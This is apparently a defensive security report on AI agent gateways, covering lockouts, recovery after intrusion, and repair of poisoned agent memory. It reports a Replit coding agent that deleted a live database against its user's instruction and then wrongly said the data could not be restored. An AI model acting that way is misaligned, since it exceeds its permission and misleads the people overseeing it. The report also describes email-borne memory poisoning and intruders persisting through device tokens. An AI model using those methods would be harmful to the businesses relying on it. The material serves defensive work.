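Someone who runs one agent on her own laptop can get most of the benefit by keeping the gateway off the internet, using a long random token for it, protecting her email and model accounts with passkeys, and giving the agent separate accounts with few rights and a spending limit. Running her own workload identity system would take more effort than it saved. She has no second person to approve changes, but she can require approval on her phone for any change to the agent's security settings. A hostile program on the laptop would then need her approval on the phone to change them.

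A small firm such as the shop can rent a login service that supports passkeys. If security keys cost $50 each, buying two for each of the shop's two administrators would cost $200. Staff time will probably cost more, because someone has to set up the roles, the private network for the console and the rules for temporary elevated access. The shop should start with passkeys, separate accounts for each agent and payment limits. It can reserve two-person approval for rare changes, such as raising the refund limit, and use short-lived credentials where its hosting company already provides them.

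Automation becomes more worthwhile as the number of agents grows. A company with 500 agents that each use four API keys has 2,000 keys, and replacing each one every 90 days would mean about 8,000 replacements a year. Workload identities could eliminate most of these replacements. An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a company's administrators see and control which MCP servers its agents can use, so employees don't have to connect each service themselves.

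But the large company also becomes more dependent on its central authorization server. An attacker who takes over that server could issue tokens for many systems. If tokens last ten minutes and the server fails, every agent that relies on it will lose access within ten minutes.

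## How can legitimate users be locked out, and how is control recovered?

A failed authorization server locks out staff and agents by accident. An attacker can lock them out by changing credentials, triggering login limits, destroying data or using up the capacity they need. The evidence involving agents is stronger for some of these methods than for others.

| Method | Evidence involving agents | Evidence from other systems |
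|---|---|---|
| Changing credentials or ownership | Zenity Labs overwrote a LiteLLM administrator's login in a test. | Intruders often change the password of an account they take over. |
| Triggering login limits | The risk exists on any console that locks accounts after wrong guesses. | Bidders in online auctions could lock out their rivals. |
| Deleting or encrypting data | Strangers could change Moltbook's database, but Wiz described no deletions. | Attackers wiped thousands of MongoDB databases in 2017. |
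| Flooding memory or using up quotas | In tests, newer entries pushed an older one out of search results. | Junk traffic makes websites unavailable. |

### Destroyed data and crowded memories

MongoDB is a database program that many companies once left open to the internet without a password. In January 2017, the security researcher Victor Gevers reported that attackers were deleting the data in these databases and leaving a note demanding 0.2 bitcoin to return it. By the middle of the month, researchers had counted more than 27,000 affected databases. Gevers warned that the attackers had often kept no copy, so paying would not bring the data back. The same attack would work on an agent's memory store if it were left exposed to the internet without a password.

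A backup helps only if the intruder cannot delete it, so the gateway's account should have no access to the shop's backups. The shop should also keep some backups for longer than a false memory is likely to go unnoticed. If it keeps them for only 30 days and discovers in April a false note written in February, every backup will contain the note.

Agents can destroy data without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Staff should check their backups themselves rather than rely on the agent's account of the damage.

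A flood of junk can make memories unavailable without deleting them. Suppose the shop's memory store holds ten genuine notes about returns, and each search retrieves the 20 best matches. A stranger then sends emails that add 200 junk notes on the subject. If all the notes match about equally well, a search will return only about one genuine note on average (20 × 10/210 ≈ 0.95). The stranger could easily evade a per-sender limit by using new email addresses. The shop could instead set one limit for all unknown senders together, and reserve some search results for notes written by staff.

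Spending limits can also lock out legitimate users. If the refund agent may pay $300 a day and a stranger obtains $300 in false refunds by 9 a.m., genuine customers must wait until the next day. Similarly, if the intake agent and the staff's assistant share one quota with their model provider, a large volume of mail can use it up and stop both. Separate quotas would keep the assistant running.

### How many wrong guesses should a login allow?

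MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists overly strict account lockout as CWE-645. In its example, a rival in an eBay auction enters wrong passwords for the highest bidder's account to lock that bidder out during the final minutes.

Suppose the shop's console locks an account for 15 minutes after five failed logins. A stranger can then make only 480 guesses a day, so trying the list of 150,000 likely passwords would take more than ten months instead of five minutes. But those guesses would also keep the account's owner out all day. If accounts stay locked until an administrator unlocks them, a stranger can lock out both of the shop's administrators with ten wrong guesses, leaving nobody to unlock either account.

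NIST requires login systems to limit failed attempts, but the limit can be much higher than five. *NIST & Compliance*, a page by the login software vendor Avatier, gives the maximum as 100 consecutive failures. The 2017 edition of NIST's guidelines explains that wrong guesses can lock the owner out, whether they come from an attacker or from the owner's own typing mistakes. It recommends passwords complex enough that the system can tolerate a modest number of errors.

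A hundred guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code and practically no chance of finding a long random token, but they would probably find a very common password. NIST therefore also recommends a blocklist large enough to exclude the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit.

A console can slow guesses in other ways. *INFO5301 NIST Digital Identity Guidelines*, a set of course notes, lists puzzles that are hard for automated programs, waiting periods, and accepting logins only from network addresses the owner has used successfully before. The choice between a limit on the account and a limit on each address matters most to the owner:

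| Limit | Time to try 150,000 passwords | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the account for 15 minutes after five failures | 10 months | A stranger can keep her out all day. |
| Require an hour between attempts on the account | 17 years | She may have to wait an hour too. |
| Block an address for 15 minutes after five failures | 10 months from one address, or 7.5 hours from 1,000 | She can sign in unless she shares an address with the attacker. |
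| Also allow unfamiliar devices only 100 failures in total | The attacker has to stop after 100 guesses. | She can still sign in from a familiar device. |

The last option suits the shop best, but the console must verify that a device is familiar. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), attackers could use fake device tokens to get around OpenClaw's login limit before version 2026.3.31. Limits based on addresses can instead lock everyone out after one stranger's failed logins, if the gateway is behind a reverse proxy and records the proxy's address for every visitor.

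A console that accepts only passkeys avoids most of this trade-off. An attacker cannot guess a passkey's signature, so the console does not need to lock an account after failed logins. It may still need to limit requests to avoid overloading the server.

### Why a new token may not remove an intruder

An OpenClaw gateway issues tokens to approved devices and can also have a token that several users share. It uses information about where a browser is connecting from to decide whether to trust a new device. OSV's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) describes how an attacker could falsify this information and obtain a lasting device token with administrator rights. The device token kept working after the gateway's operators changed the shared one.

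Suppose a temporary worker has the shared token in December and uses the flaw to register his laptop. The managers change the shared token when he leaves in January, but his laptop can still connect. With administrator rights, he could remove the managers' devices and change the shared token again, locking them out.

OSV rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and lists versions before 2026.5.22 as affected. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026), an attacker already needed enough network or login access to reach the registration process. A stranger on the open internet could not use this flaw alone, so a former colleague is a more realistic attacker.

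Other OpenClaw flaws left intruders connected after operators had tried to remove them. OSV's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) reports that changing the shared token did not close existing connections. Before version 2026.3.31, changing a device's own token also left existing connections open, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026). *CVE-2026-53843* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a device session that survived revocation and could regain its access without new approval.

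After a break-in, staff need to cancel open sessions, registered devices and tokens separately, even if the software is supposed to cancel them together.

### An order for recovery

If the shop replaces its credentials first, an intruder with an open administrator session may be able to read the new ones. The following order avoids that problem:

1. **Isolate the gateway.** Staff disconnect it from the network and stop its scheduled jobs, but do not wipe the machine. They also suspend its keys at the mail, model and payment services, because an intruder who copied the keys can use them elsewhere.
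2. **Preserve the logs.** They copy the logs, settings, device list and memory store before changing anything, and check the log against the latest hash held by the accountant.
3. **Revoke every session and device.** This includes the managers' own, since an intruder may have registered a device under a familiar name.
4. **Replace the credentials.** Staff do this from a clean computer and cover every service the gateway could reach.
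5. **Restore the settings.** They compare users, roles, tools, instructions and sandbox settings with a copy from before the break-in.
6. **Restore memory.** This comes last because an agent with hostile settings could corrupt it again. In the meantime, agents can work without memory.

Isolation also interrupts legitimate work, so the shop needs a way to issue urgent refunds by hand. Otherwise a false alarm could cause the outage an attacker wanted.

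An old copy of the settings may be genuine but no longer safe to use. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines whether security-relevant facts remain valid after an agent returns to an earlier state. In the shop's case, a copy from December would restore the temporary worker's access. It might also list a used one-time approval as unused, allowing the refund agent to make the same payment twice. Before reconnecting the gateway, staff need to update the restored copy to reflect any access removed and approvals used since it was made.

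### Emergency accounts and separate channels

The managers cannot follow these steps through the console if the intruder has removed their accounts. An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, gives them another way in. It has administrator rights, but nobody uses it for daily work. The shop could register two security keys for it and keep them in sealed envelopes in different safes, so that the managers still have one key after a fire or theft.

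The emergency account should not depend on the login service, phone or mailbox that the managers normally use. Microsoft recommends two emergency accounts for its cloud login service. Any use of the account should alert both managers and the accountant, and staff should test it regularly, because an expired key or forgotten PIN would make it useless. An intruder with full administrator rights might delete the emergency account, so the shop needs a way to restore access without using the console.

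If the shop runs the gateway on its own computer, someone with physical access can stop the program and restore its login settings. With a hosted service, the provider has to decide who owns the account. An intruder may have changed the registered owner and contact address, so the shop should agree with the provider in advance on how to prove ownership, for instance by having the provider call a number written in the contract.

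A recovery message must also go through a channel the intruder does not control. Many services email a reset link, but the shop's gateway may have permission to read the mailbox that receives it. An intruder who controls the gateway could then use the link. The recovery address should therefore belong to a mailbox that no agent can read.

Recovery can also fail when its tools depend on the system that has broken down. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The outage disabled many of the internal tools engineers normally used to fix such problems, so the company had to send people to the data centres. A shop that keeps its recovery instructions only in its agents' shared memory would similarly lose access to them if that memory became unavailable.

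### Why deleting one memory is not enough

Even after the managers regain control of the gateway and delete the stranger's false receipt waiver, a weekly summary may still repeat it, and the search index may still contain its embedding. The refund agent may also have saved a procedure that skips the receipt check. This procedure is especially hard to find because it may not mention the stranger or the waiver.

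Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026), *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, in which agents repeatedly developed new skills from earlier work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. A repair based on perfect knowledge of which skills descended from the harmful ones recovered more, but not all of it. Such complete knowledge is rarely available in real systems, so the shop should expect a repair of its learned procedures to work less well.

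Provenance records can at least identify the known descendants. Zep Agent Skills, another system that Lin and colleagues describe, links each skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the software withdraws the dependent skills from search until they are repaired. This loses less than deleting them permanently, because some of the skills may still be useful.

Agents also make mistakes when they clean up their own memory. *MemSecBench* tested 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. After a false memory entered the store, researchers asked the agent in neutral terms to repair its memory, without telling it which entry was false. They then checked whether the false content was gone and whether every memory the agent needed had survived.

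| Outcome, averaged over the 24 combinations | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| False memory removed or corrected | 86.3% |
| All needed memories kept | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In about 30% of cases, the repair therefore looked successful if the researchers checked only whether the false memory was gone, but the agent had also lost something it needed. Results depended heavily on which agent, model and memory system were combined. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw succeeded in 93.3% of cases and Hermes in 24.0%, so choosing the right memory system does not by itself ensure a good repair.

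The researchers ran each case once and used a language model to judge the results. The model agreed with two human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 500 labels. The repair also began soon after the write, before weeks of use could produce further summaries and procedures. In the shop, an agent might have more trouble finding every copy, although a manager who already knew about the waiver could make a more specific request.

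*MemSecBench* fills part of a gap that the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identified a month earlier. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 dealt with recovery, and none of those reported how often recovery succeeded, how much information it lost and what it cost.

### Returning to an earlier version

The shop could restore its whole memory to its state before the stranger's mail arrived, so that it wouldn't have to search for each copy. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves a complete snapshot whenever the memory changes. A user can restore a snapshot by giving its number or by describing the point they want in ordinary language.

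ChronoMem often chose the wrong snapshot when given a description. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, it chose the correct version 20.5% of the time and had it among its first five candidates 38.9% of the time. On a second benchmark, the paper gives the exact-match rate as 33.4% in one place and 39.4% in another. A manager should therefore check a version's number and contents before restoring it. A rollback also removes all later versions from ChronoMem's history, which is another reason to copy the store first.

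Restoring a snapshot worked better than asking a model to ignore newer information. Su and colleagues tested both on LoCoMo with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Answers scored 36.1 out of 100 after a rollback, but only 2.3 when they left the memory unchanged and told the model to answer as if the memory had been rolled back. Telling an agent to disregard the false waiver would therefore be a weak substitute for removing it.

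But a rollback also removes genuine notes. If the shop saves 40 notes a day and returns to a snapshot from 60 days ago, it loses about 2,400 notes to remove one false entry and the notes derived from it. Staff could restore important notes after checking their sources, but restoring notes automatically might bring back the false ones too.

A rollback must also respect decisions made since the snapshot. Lin and colleagues express this requirement as

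L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

M_t is the current memory, and M_t₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀. L selects the part that agents can currently use, and P_t applies the deletions and access rules now in force. For example, if a customer had the shop erase her address in March, restoring the memory from February must not bring the address back.

### The cost of deleting every descendant

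The encryption system LinEra makes a deleted source's descendants unreadable without having to find them first. A summary's key depends on the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote the summary. Once the software makes a source's key impossible to recreate, nobody can recreate the keys of its descendants either.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested whether deleted information could be recovered, using 71 invented secrets hidden in ten long conversations. After the system had deleted the secrets, an attacker with every file and the current keys could still recover 70 from an ordinary store. When each record had an independent key, the attacker could still recover 67, because the model had copied information into other memories, but with LinEra the attacker could recover none. LinEra's guarantee assumes that the software records every source the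 model could see, and it does not cover copies that left the system earlier.

A simple formula predicts how many useful memories are lost in the process. If *p* is the share of conversation turns (individual messages) deleted at random and *f* is the number of turns behind a memory, then

P(memory survives) ≈ (1 − p)^f

When the shop deletes 1% of its turns, a summary of 100 turns has a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 96% for a note based on four turns. That is why the same deletion lost 73.0% of derived memories with whole-session summaries and only 3.8% with four-turn ones. The session summaries also drew on earlier summaries, so they depended on an average of 181.5 turns each.

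Ameur and colleagues restored the lost accuracy by having the model write new memories from the remaining sources. For the session summaries, this meant rewriting 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The shop could do the same only if it still had the original mail. If it deletes mail after 30 days but keeps summaries for years, it may be unable to rebuild the older summaries.

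The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so larger models might copy secrets more or less often. Memory loss depends on what a model reads, so a more capable model would not prevent it. With Mem0's default settings, only 3 of 130 memories survived a similar deletion.

Someone could use this wide reach to cause a lockout. If a customer can have his emails erased on request, and each email contributed to many summaries, a few lawful requests could make much of the shop's memory unreadable. Basing each summary on only a few emails would limit the damage, and the shop could prepare replacement summaries before it deletes anything.

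### Payments and messages remain

Restoring the shop's memory doesn't return money the refund agent has paid out or withdraw emails it has sent. Su and colleagues exclude these outside effects from ChronoMem. Staff need a separate list of what the agent has done since the false memory first appeared, taken from the bank statement, the mail server and the other services it used. They can then correct what customers were told, warn other companies whose agents may have saved the false information, and ask the bank to recover payments.

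Restored memory can also cause new mistakes because it lacks records of genuine actions taken after the backup. If the shop restores its February memory, the refund agent will have no record of the refunds it paid in March, and a customer could claim one again. The payment service should therefore check its own record of past refunds before paying.
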